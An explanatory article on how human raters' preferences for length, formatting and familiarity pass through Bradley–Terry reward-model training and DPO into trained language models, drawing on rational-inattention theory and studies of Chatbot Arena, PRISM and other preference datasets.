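# How human raters' preferences for length, format and familiarity get into reward models

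## How do human comparisons become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers collect thousands of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives any answer a single score, and engineers then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. The method suits tasks without an answer key, such as writing a story. No program can verify a story's pace or plot, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

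Raters respond to quality, but they may also choose an answer because it is longer, has a tidy list or uses familiar phrasing, before they have checked its content. Properties that raters can see without checking the content are called surface features. If raters' choices tend towards these features, a reward model trained on those choices can learn to score them higher, because of how training turns choices into scores.

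### From the rater's screen to a comparison label

The usual starting point is a language model that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI then took to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers, which the model learned to imitate on about 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors then compared the model's own answers with one another, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these comparisons. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored its answers, with no human involved.

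The middle step relies on an observation in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert gives a small example in *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and says only that it's physics. The rater picks A. The record of that choice, with the prompt and both answers, is a comparison label.

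For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's public set of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang and colleagues asked raters to score each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and to justify the score in one or two sentences. Raters could check facts on the internet but could not use a language model. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. They published the pairs with a final score of zero but did not train the reward model on them.

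Raters often use a graded scale to compare answers, but training commonly discards most of the grading. Early work at Anthropic used eight levels, but according to Lambert, training still reduced them to a binary signal, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one shown, so both may be wrong or both right.

Raters often disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues report that two InstructGPT raters made the same choice 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, reported agreement of about 73% among its raters, ranging from roughly 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A reward model therefore has to learn how often people choose an answer, because raters are not unanimous on most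 pairs.

### Log odds and the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers, A and B, and 70 choose A. The odds in favour of A are 70 to 30, and the log odds of choosing A are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Log odds are convenient because they treat the two answers evenly. An even split gives zero, and if 70 raters had chosen B, the log odds of choosing A would be about −0.85.

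| Share choosing A | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 to 50 | 0 |
| 53% | 53 to 47 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 70 to 30 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 90 to 10 | 2.20 |

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, links these figures to scores. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the log odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their scores:

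ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) ) = r(A) − r(B)

Solved for the probability, the same assumption reads:

P(A over B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any difference d into a probability between 0 and 1. In the example, the gap between the scores of A and B has to be 0.85, because σ(0.85) is 0.70.

Under this assumption, if raters prefer A to B by 7 to 3, and B to a third answer C by 3 to 2, the two score gaps add up and the odds multiply. Raters must then prefer A to C by 7 to 2, or about 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

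People's choices follow this rule, the Bradley–Terry model, only roughly. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems fair. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across the data, the log odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. The failure is real but modest, and correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The study used one score per model across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores a single answer to a single prompt. Bakshi and colleagues offer the extension to reward models as a hypothesis.

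### Fitting the scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. Where the original produced a probability for each possible next word, the new layer produces one number for the whole text of prompt and answer. At first the numbers mean nothing. Training adjusts them by way of a loss, a penalty that falls as the model's predictions improve. For one comparison label the loss is:

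loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The reward model assigns a probability to the rater's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 0.85 in favour of the chosen answer lowers the loss to 0.36, while the same gap in favour of the rejected answer raises it to 1.20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, so the statistics are the same as for an ordinary yes-or-no prediction.

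With 70 labels for A and 30 for B, the average loss as a function of the gap d is:

−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d)

The slope of the average loss with respect to the score gap d is σ(d) − 0.7. It is zero when the predicted probability equals the observed share, at d = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. A larger gap raises the loss. At d = 2, the model would predict that 88% of raters choose A, and the average loss would be 0.73, worse than the 0.69 it would get from giving both answers the same score. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the reward model to reproduce the raters' split, whatever caused it.

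Hardly any pair gets 100 raters. Most get a handful, whose choices are merged into one label. Training on that label alone would keep widening the gap between the pair's two scores. Shared parameters limit this, because the network uses the same ones to compute every score from the text and fits them to thousands of pairs together. The model therefore learns which properties of answers go with being chosen, and these can include surface features. If raters picked the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100, a reward model would fit the labels better by adding 0.2 to the longer answer's score.

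To measure how well reward models generalize to new people, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of unseen raters 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the raters. This is less reassuring if what the raters share is a habit rather than a sense of quality.

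The loss contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the loss. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt, because raters never compare answers to different prompts. A score of 5 on a question about the sky and a score of 3 on a question about tax therefore do not show that the first answer is better. Because the loss does not set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the answers written by their raters averaged zero.

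### From scores to a trained policy

The language model in its final stage of training is the policy. It receives a prompt, writes an answer, gets a score from the reward model, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Unchecked, this would carry it towards strange text on which the reward model has never had training and whose scores mean little. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. With λ for the strength of the penalty, the policy maximises:

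average score − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Raters take no part at this stage, so human judgement affects the policy only through the reward model's score.

A popular shortcut drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known mathematical fact: for any set of scores and any λ, one can write down the policy that best solves the penalised problem. They turned the formula round, so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

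r(answer) = λ ln( probability under the policy / probability under the starting model ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term would be very hard to compute because it involves every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, where the term cancels. Engineers can put the remaining terms into the logistic loss above and train the policy on comparison labels in one step.

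Direct preference optimisation is simpler to run and keeps the same link between choices and scores. An answer's score is now implicit in how much more likely the policy has become to give it. If the labels favour a surface feature, the policy learns that preference this way too.

### Random error and systematic bias

Labels contain mistakes, and one might hope that a large enough collection cancels them. Whether it does depends on the kind of mistake.

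Unbiased raters would split evenly between two equally good answers, A and B. In a sample of 100 labels, the share choosing A will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points by chance. The typical difference falls to half a point with 10,000 labels and a twentieth of a point with a million. It shrinks because random errors, such as one rater misreading A and another misreading B, offset each other over many labels.

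Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, but something makes some raters more likely to choose A. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through an example in which raters label under stress. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the effect. If a fifth of the labels come from affected raters, and stress raises those raters' chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points, the overall probability of choosing A rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits this probability exactly scores A higher than B by ln(53/47), or about 0.12.

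The same arithmetic applies to any consistent cause, such as a preference for long answers. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.53 more precise but does not bring it back to 0.50. After 100 labels, an analyst could attribute a 53 to 47 split to chance. After 10,000, the same split is six standard errors from even, and the analyst would be very confident, but wrong, that A is the better answer.

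Careless clicking falls between the two cases. If a fifth of raters pick at random in the 70–30 example, the share for A drops to 66% and the score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. Collecting more labels does not fix this either, but A still scores higher. A bias towards one kind of answer is more dangerous because it can give the wrong answer the higher score.

Raters can agree and still be biased, because a shared habit makes them agree. A filter that keeps the most consistent ratings, like the one Wang and colleagues used, therefore removes accidental errors but leaves the habit in place. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who work under the same conditions provide less independent evidence than the same number of independent raters would. In their illustrative figures, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to about 48 independent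 raters, and the shift of three points is unchanged.

### One number for everything

In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert shows a rater choosing between two replies that name the capital of France. One says only "Paris". The other adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the rater prefers it. The rater may have found the extra facts useful, or the longer reply may just have looked more thorough. The loss doesn't include the reason, even where the rater wrote one down, so training would raise the longer reply's score by the same amount in either case.

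*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) treats such a choice as a mixture of a default, which the rater brings without weighing the answers, and the deliberative value that careful examination would find. If the default is strong enough, it can produce a reversal, in which the worse answer gets the higher score. The reward model receives the mixture as a single number, which reflects the rater's default as well as the answer's quality.

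## What separates a rater's default from a deliberate judgement?

Xing writes the mixture of default and deliberative value as a sum. When a rater compares answers A and B, the log odds of choosing A are:

log odds = η + β × ( R*(A) − R*(B) )

The default, η, stays the same whether A is good or bad. The second term depends on the real difference in quality between the answers, as far as the rater notices it. If a long answer and a short one swapped content but kept their length and layout, only the second term would change sign.

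### The three terms

Xing defines R*, the deliberative value of an answer, as the evaluation that the people commissioning the labels want a rater to make after processing all the relevant information. If they want factual accuracy, a charming answer with a wrong date has a low R*, however many raters enjoy it. The definition takes the criterion as given and leaves open who should set it.

The attention multiplier, β, is zero or more. At zero, a rater's choice gives no information about which answer is better. The larger β is, the more reliably the rater picks the better answer. It can differ between pairs of answers as well as between raters, since some mistakes are obvious and others take an hour to find.

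The default, η, covers everything else that affects the rater's choice. Xing includes in it the rater's expectations, the order of the answers on the screen, their format, and whatever catches the rater's attention.

Suppose raters' default adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing the longer answer. If the two answers are equally good, 62% of raters choose the longer one. Now suppose the shorter answer is better by one unit of R*. If β is 2, the log odds of choosing the longer answer are 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and only 18% choose it. If β is 0.2, the log odds are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and 57% choose it, even though the default and the difference in quality are the same. Most raters choose the worse answer whenever the default in its favour exceeds β times the difference in R*.

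Both kinds of influence show up in a laboratory task that Xing reanalysed. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the real difference was known exactly. Estimates of β ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. At the smallest difference, those values correspond to choosing correctly about 61% and 94% of the time. At a given real difference, an extra second of looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one full step of real difference. This does not prove that looking longer affects the choice, because people may also look longer at a bar they are already leaning towards. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging essays.

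*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) treats every bias as a lapse of attention, with no separate default. It replaces β with a single "rationality" multiplier, which a language model lowers for each label that looks like the product of a cognitive bias. This is a sensible way to discount suspect labels, but it doesn't fully describe raters. Lowering the multiplier towards zero moves choices towards an even split, but can't make raters more likely to choose the response with the lower reward.

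The paper's opening example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. Random guessing would produce an even split, so something must push people towards the wrong answer, and η accounts for that push.

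### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Even without defaults, raters can split 55 to 45 on two pairs of answers when the gap in R* is much larger in one pair than in the other. In the first pair, both answers competently explain why the sky is blue, but one is slightly clearer, by 0.2 units of R*. Raters see this easily, so β is 1. In the second pair, both answers are about a medicine, and one omits a dangerous interaction. They differ by 4 units, but raters would have to look the interaction up and few do, so β is 0.05. Multiplying β by the difference in R* gives log odds of 0.2 for both pairs, which corresponds to the 55 to 45 split.

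Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality, like the one about the sky, from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, like the one about the medicine. A reward model that fits the labels gives both pairs the same small score gap. That gap is correct for the explanations of the sky, where choosing the wrong one would do little harm, but for the medicine pair it is a twentieth of the real difference. Xing worries most that hidden differences are often the ones that matter most for safety. Examples include a fluent answer that subtly misleads, a plan that looks helpful but has long-run risks, and a reply that satisfies the wording of a request but defeats its purpose.

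Economists faced the same difficulty long before reward models existed. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces it to Block and Marschak's 1960 observation that ordinary records of choices don't separate what people value from what they perceive. A shopper who passes over the cheaper of two identical tins may not care about the price or may not have seen it.

Giving raters more time or a reliable reference work would affect the pairs differently. If it raised β to 1 for the medicine, about 98% of raters would choose the complete answer, while the split over the sky would stay at 55 to 45.

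A default can also make raters split evenly between two answers when one is much better. Suppose raters favour longer answers by 2 in log odds, and the shorter answer's better content counts for 2 in the other direction. The sum is zero, so the labels show a tie, even though the raters noticed the difference in quality.

### How costly attention leads to the equation

The idea that quality is multiplied and the default added comes from rational inattention, a theory in economics. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) modelled people who can take in only a limited amount of information but use that capacity as well as possible. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, applied the idea to choices among a few options and replaced the fixed limit with a deduction from utility for each unit of information.

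Rational inattention models measure information by how much it reduces uncertainty. If a rater learns by asking well-chosen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code runs or a quotation is genuine, the effort is proportional to the number of questions they expect to ask. The effort per unit of information is κ, and one unit is worth about 1.44 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) explains that when κ is positive, a person may leave some uncertainty unresolved because learning more would not be worth the effort.

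The facts that bear on a comparison are its evidence. The rater does not know the evidence in advance but has expectations about it. Let P(A) be the chance that the rater chooses A given the actual evidence, and p(A) the chance averaged over all the evidence the rater thinks possible. The rater decides how closely the choice should follow the evidence, so as to maximise:

expected payoff − κ × information

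Here information is the average of ln( P(choice) / p(choice) ). A rater who ignores the evidence chooses A with the same probability whatever the evidence is. P and p are then equal, so the logarithm is zero and the information carries no penalty. The penalty grows as the choice varies more with the evidence.

Take one possible state of the evidence, and suppose the rater moves a sliver of probability from B to A in that state. The expected payoff changes in proportion to the difference between the payoffs, u(A) − u(B). The information bill changes in the same proportion to κ times the difference between the two logarithms. (The move also nudges the averages p(A) and p(B), but their effects on the bill cancel.) At the rater's best strategy, no such move can bring a gain, so the two changes must be equal:

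u(A) − u(B) = κ × [ ln( P(A) / p(A) ) − ln( P(B) / p(B) ) ]

Dividing by κ and rearranging gives:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = ln( p(A) / p(B) ) + (1/κ) × ( u(A) − u(B) )

The left side is the log odds of choosing A given the evidence. On the right, the payoff difference is multiplied by 1/κ, so β = 1/κ. The remaining term, ln( p(A) / p(B) ), is the default. It depends on what the rater expects and on how much effort it takes to get information, but not on how good A and B actually are in this comparison.

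Matějka and McKay show that doubling every payoff has exactly the same effect on behaviour as halving κ, which makes information easier to acquire. On this account, raters with more to gain from a correct label would read more closely. Real people may respond less than the theory predicts. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* lists low responsiveness to incentives among the known departures from it.

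In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) set κ to 1 and rewrite the result by adding the logarithm of each option's overall choice rate to its payoff. The person then chooses by the ordinary logistic rule. The logarithm is never above zero, and it lowers the payoff of rarely chosen options most. The default therefore gives an option that usually wins an advantage, even in cases where it is poor.

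The advantage disappears if nothing distinguishes the options before the person examines them. Matějka and McKay prove that the overall choice rates are then equal. The default is therefore zero, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with scores equal to the payoffs divided by κ. This means the usual training assumption is well justified for answers that look alike at first glance. This justification fails when one answer is visibly longer or more neatly laid out and the rater has learned to expect something from that difference.

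### A worked example with a longer and a shorter answer

Suppose raters know from experience that the longer of two answers is better 60% of the time. They get 1 point for choosing the better answer and 0 for choosing the worse one. They can examine the answers as closely as they like, but they lose κ points for each unit of information they gather.

Let p be the overall chance of choosing the longer answer and g the 60% expectation. By the equation above, the odds of choosing it are p/(1 − p) times e^(1/κ) when it is better, and p/(1 − p) divided by e^(1/κ) when it is worse. As probabilities:

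chance when it is better = p e^(1/κ) / ( p e^(1/κ) + 1 − p )

chance when it is worse = p / ( p + (1 − p) e^(1/κ) )

The average of these two chances, weighted by g and 1 − g, has to equal p, because p is by definition the overall chance. This condition has one solution between 0 and 1 in which raters sometimes choose each answer:

p = ( g(1 + e^(1/κ)) − 1 ) / ( e^(1/κ) − 1 )

With κ = 1, e^(1/κ) is 2.718 and p is (0.6 × 3.718 − 1) / 1.718, or about 0.72. The default is ln(0.72/0.28), about 0.93. When the longer answer is worse, the quality difference subtracts 1, which leaves log odds of −0.07, so raters choose the longer answer 48% of the time.

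| Cost κ | Default η | Choose longer overall | Choose longer when it is better | Choose longer when it is worse | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 63% | 93% | 19% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.93 | 72% | 87% | 48% | 73% |
| 2 | 2.29 | 91% | 94% | 86% | 62% |
| 2.47 or more | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Raising κ from 1 to 2 halves β, so the quality difference counts for 0.5 instead of 1. It also more than doubles the default, because raters who look less rely more on what they expect. Together, these changes raise the share of raters who choose the longer answer when it is worse from 48% to 86%. The share passes 50% at a κ of about 1.04.

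At some price raters stop looking at all. The formula reaches p = 1 when e^(1/κ) equals g/(1 − g), which is 1.5 here, so κ is 1/ln 1.5, or about 2.47. From there on, raters choose the longer answer every time. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supply the test that confirms this is their best strategy. For this example, ignoring the shorter answer is optimal as long as:

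0.6 / e^(1/κ) + 0.4 × e^(1/κ) ≤ 1

The inequality holds when e^(1/κ) is 1.5 or less. The stronger raters' expectations are, the lower the κ at which they stop looking. If they expected the longer answer to be better 90% of the time, they would stop at a κ of 0.46. When there are many options, Caplin and colleagues find that people may never consider the ones that seem unlikely to be best, even though one of them may be the best.

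*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes an employer in the same position. The employer expects certain things of an applicant based on the applicant's group, and can make an effort to learn more. If those expectations are far enough above or below the hiring standard, the employer accepts or rejects the applicant without looking at the individual. A rater who stops examining individual answers likewise judges a short answer by what they expect of short answers.

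### Where the equation goes further than the theory

Xing describes the general equation for labels as "motivated by rather than derived from" the rational inattention formula above. The equation holds exactly in one setting, where the actual evidence is settled but unknown to the rater beforehand, the rater's payoff matches the intended criterion, and the best strategy leaves both answers some chance of winning. Given the actual evidence, the log odds are then η + β times the difference in R*, with β = 1/κ and η = ln( p(A) / p(B) ). The example with κ at 0.5, 1 or 2 is a case of this.

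Even there, the equation applies to each state of the evidence and not to the average over states. With κ = 1, the longer answer is better by 1 in 60% of pairs and worse by 1 in the other 40%, so it is better by 0.2 on average. Putting 0.2 into the equation gives 0.93 + 0.2 = 1.13, or a 76% chance of choosing the longer answer, but the correct overall figure is 72%. The equation also fails for a rater who already knows how the answers differ, because that rater would choose the better one every time.

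The default, η, also covers more in the general equation. In the exact setting, the rater's expectations and the effort needed to get information fully determine η. Xing lets it vary freely to allow for effects of order and format that no one has derived from an optimal strategy. Some of these effects may be derivable. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, finds that when options take effort to identify, choices shift towards the most common characteristics. But a free default can fit almost any pattern, which makes it hard to estimate from labels alone.

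The logistic form depends on the theory's cost function for information. Fosgerau and colleagues show that other cost functions lead to other formulas for the choice probabilities. The standard cost function also fits some tasks badly. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judge which of two colours is more common among a set of balls. A 49–51 split is much harder to judge than a 10–90 split, yet the standard function treats the two tasks alike because each answers a single yes-or-no question. Comparing answers raises the same problem. A rater may need hours to check whether a proof contains an error and far less time to check whether it contains a heading, though both are yes-or-no questions.

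So β = 1/κ is best read as an interpretation of the attention multiplier, and we shouldn't expect to estimate a rater's κ from a set of labels. The broader prediction, that people respond less to real differences when those differences are harder to learn about, is more secure. Maćkowiak and colleagues argue that many of the theory's qualitative predictions survive a change of cost function, and other models of costly information also predict this pattern.

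### A sensible bet that mislabels the exceptions

In the example, a rater who leans on length is making the best choice available, which need not reflect laziness or confusion. With κ = 1, a rater who never looks is right 60% of the time and scores 0.60 on average. Examining every pair until certain would score 1, but subtracting 0.67 for effort leaves 0.33, which is worse than not looking at all. The rater does best by looking briefly and still leaning on length. This makes 73% of choices correct and takes 0.09 in effort, for a net score of 0.64.

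Raters make mistakes more often when the longer answer is worse. With κ = 1, they choose wrongly in 48% of those pairs and in 13% of the pairs where the longer answer is better. With κ = 2, the figures are 86% and 6%. In nearly all the errors at κ = 2, the rater rejects a shorter answer that was better, so the errors do not cancel out. The people who commission the labels care about these exceptions because the raters' rule of thumb already covers the ordinary cases.

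A rater's default is also only as reliable as the experience behind it. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for decisions that people make repeatedly, such as a personnel manager reading hundreds of CVs a day. Raters who compare answers for a living seem to fit that description, since repetition teaches them what to look for. But Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that mistaken expectations do extra harm in this theory, because they distort what people pay attention to as well as what they conclude.

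Suppose the raters with κ = 2 move to a new batch in which the longer answer is better only 40% of the time, but they still expect 60%. They choose the longer answer in 89% of pairs and are right in 46%, which is less than the 50% they would get by choosing at random. Raters with the same κ who knew about the change would favour the shorter answer and be right 62% of the time.

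## How strongly do length and format sway human raters?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI paper, raters preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the ones the posters had written, but the model's summaries were also longer. When the researchers adjusted for length, the model's win rate fell by about five percentage points, to about 65%, so length explained roughly a quarter of its lead over 50%. Raters aren't necessarily wrong to prefer longer summaries, since a longer summary may cover more of the post, and the right length depends on what the reader wants.

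Style can also affect judgements of accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Asking raters to score accuracy separately therefore doesn't guarantee that style won't affect the score.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with one strength for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four style terms to the equation:

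log odds that the left answer wins = s(left) − s(right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here s is the strength of the model that wrote the answer. Each z compares the two answers on one style feature: length, headers, lists or bold text. Each γ shows how strongly votes follow that feature, and a computer fits all the strengths and all the γ values to the votes together. For length, z starts from this ratio:

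(length of left − length of right) / (length of left + length of right)

Length is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Dividing by the total makes the comparison proportional. An extra 20 tokens gives a ratio of 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalised the ratios so that the coefficients for different features are comparable. The figures from August 2024 were:

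| Feature | γ with all four features | γ without length | Votes for the answer with one unit more, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 50.5% |

Length sways raters far more than the other features do. Lists seem important when the regression omits length, but including length cuts their coefficient by almost three quarters, probably because answers with lists tend to be long.

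A split of 56 to 44 is a mild preference, but correcting for it moved some models many places on the leaderboard. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. Many models were so closely matched that a small effect from style could change their order.

Later rankings correct for more factors. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds corrections for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

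### A single rule about length

Another way to measure how strongly length sways raters is to count how many of their choices a crude rule can reproduce. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to apply short written rules to pairs of answers that people had already judged. One rule was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", and another was to select the answer with a numbered list. The paper used pairs from Chatbot Arena, from AlpacaEval, in which four people judged each pair, and from PRISM, in which 1,396 people from many countries rated answers from 21 models.

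| Dataset | Pairs | Length rule matches people | Pairs where it applies | List rule matches people | Pairs where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 648 | 52.2% | 80.4% | 73.4% | 12.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 5,115 | 57.1% | 97.1% | 62.3% | 45.5% |
| PRISM | 7,490 | 57.7% | 96.9% | 71.6% | 17.7% |

On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a rule that considers only excess length matches raters' choices slightly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. In log odds, its match rates are 0.29 and 0.31, close to the 0.249 that LMSYS found for one unit of length, although the two measures differ. On AlpacaEval, the rule matched 52.2% of choices, but it applied to only about 520 pairs, too few to distinguish that result from chance.

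The rule is an imperfect measure of length because "overly lengthy" describes a fault, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answer had it instead of counting words. But GPT-4o-mini reached a verdict on 97% of pairs in the two larger datasets, so it probably picked the longer answer most of the time.

Raters reacted much more strongly against vagueness. Where one answer stood out as "overly general and vague", raters chose it only 27% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 26% on PRISM.

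### Format at equal length

Findeis and colleagues' list rule does not separate lists from the extra words that often come with them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) held length constant in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They converted the two answers in each pair into numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, broke each difference down into a few recurring features, and a language model described each feature in words. This let them find preferences that nobody had thought to look for. They then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in word count included in the same equation.

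One analysis of Chatbot Arena pairs excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. In the remaining pairs, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points at equal length. This is the difference between having more of this formatting than the rival answer and having less, so it could mean winning 59.5% of the time rather than 40.5%.

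This effect is much larger than LMSYS's coefficients for layout suggest. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. LMSYS divided the effect of layout among three counts that tend to rise together, and its votes included coding and mathematics, where correctness can decide the vote. Movva and colleagues compared heavily formatted answers with plain ones on questions of taste and advice.

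The preference was stronger still in Community Alignment, a dataset in which one language model wrote four deliberately different answers to each prompt. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. But raters disagreed about this feature more than about any other, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn to favour bullet points for everyone.

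Raters preferred structured formatting across the datasets studied, but the effect of tone varied. Visitors to Chatbot Arena and Reddit favoured informal answers and flippant jokes. Raters in PRISM disliked informality, and those in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected, disliked flippant jokes. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so one reward model may be trained on conflicting labels.

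### A liking for length or for what length brings

These figures do not show that raters like length in itself. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes, rather than names that come earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley–Terry model lacks this background knowledge, so if both differences are among its features, it treats them as equally plausible reasons.

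If every extra 100 words in a dataset brought one more useful fact, a rater who always chose the answer with more facts would produce the same labels as a rater who always chose the longer answer. No statistical analysis of those labels could tell the two raters apart. A pair in which the longer answer only repeated itself would distinguish them, but the dataset has no such pair.

Real datasets are less extreme, but the two influences still mix. Let d be how much longer one answer is than the other. Suppose length itself adds c × d to the log odds, and the longer answer is also better by q × d units of deliberative value, R*, on average. With the attention multiplier β, the average effect of length on the log odds is:

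c × d + β × q × d = (c + βq) × d

A regression of votes on length estimates roughly the sum, c + βq. LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 could come entirely from length itself, with q at zero. It could also combine about 0.35 from better content with −0.10 from length itself, in which case raters would dislike the extra words but still choose longer answers for their content.

The model strengths in LMSYS's equation remove only part of this problem, because they account for one model being better than another on average, but not for a model's answers being longer when they contain more useful content. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Subtracting the effect of length would then penalise the answer for its reasoning. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that surface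 features carry some information about quality and are correlated with one another, so preference data alone cannot fully show which of them are spurious.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM dataset, in which each participant wrote a prompt, read answers from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. To narrow the possible explanations, they compared only answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt, and they adjusted for average differences between models and for position on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings and 3.69 for similarity to the prompt, a rough sign of relevance. These differences are modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between a person's highest and lowest ratings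 for one prompt.

Later in the conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model, and the figure for length fell to 1.84. Cases in which one model was both wordier and better at a particular kind of question may have inflated the earlier figure, and same-model pairs rule these out. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different stages of the conversation. Still, participants showed some preference for length even when one model wrote both answers.

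Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, but the density of names and numbers per 100 words had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed. Participants may have noticed a real difference rather than mistaken length for substance, because the longer of two equally dense answers contains more names and numbers in total.

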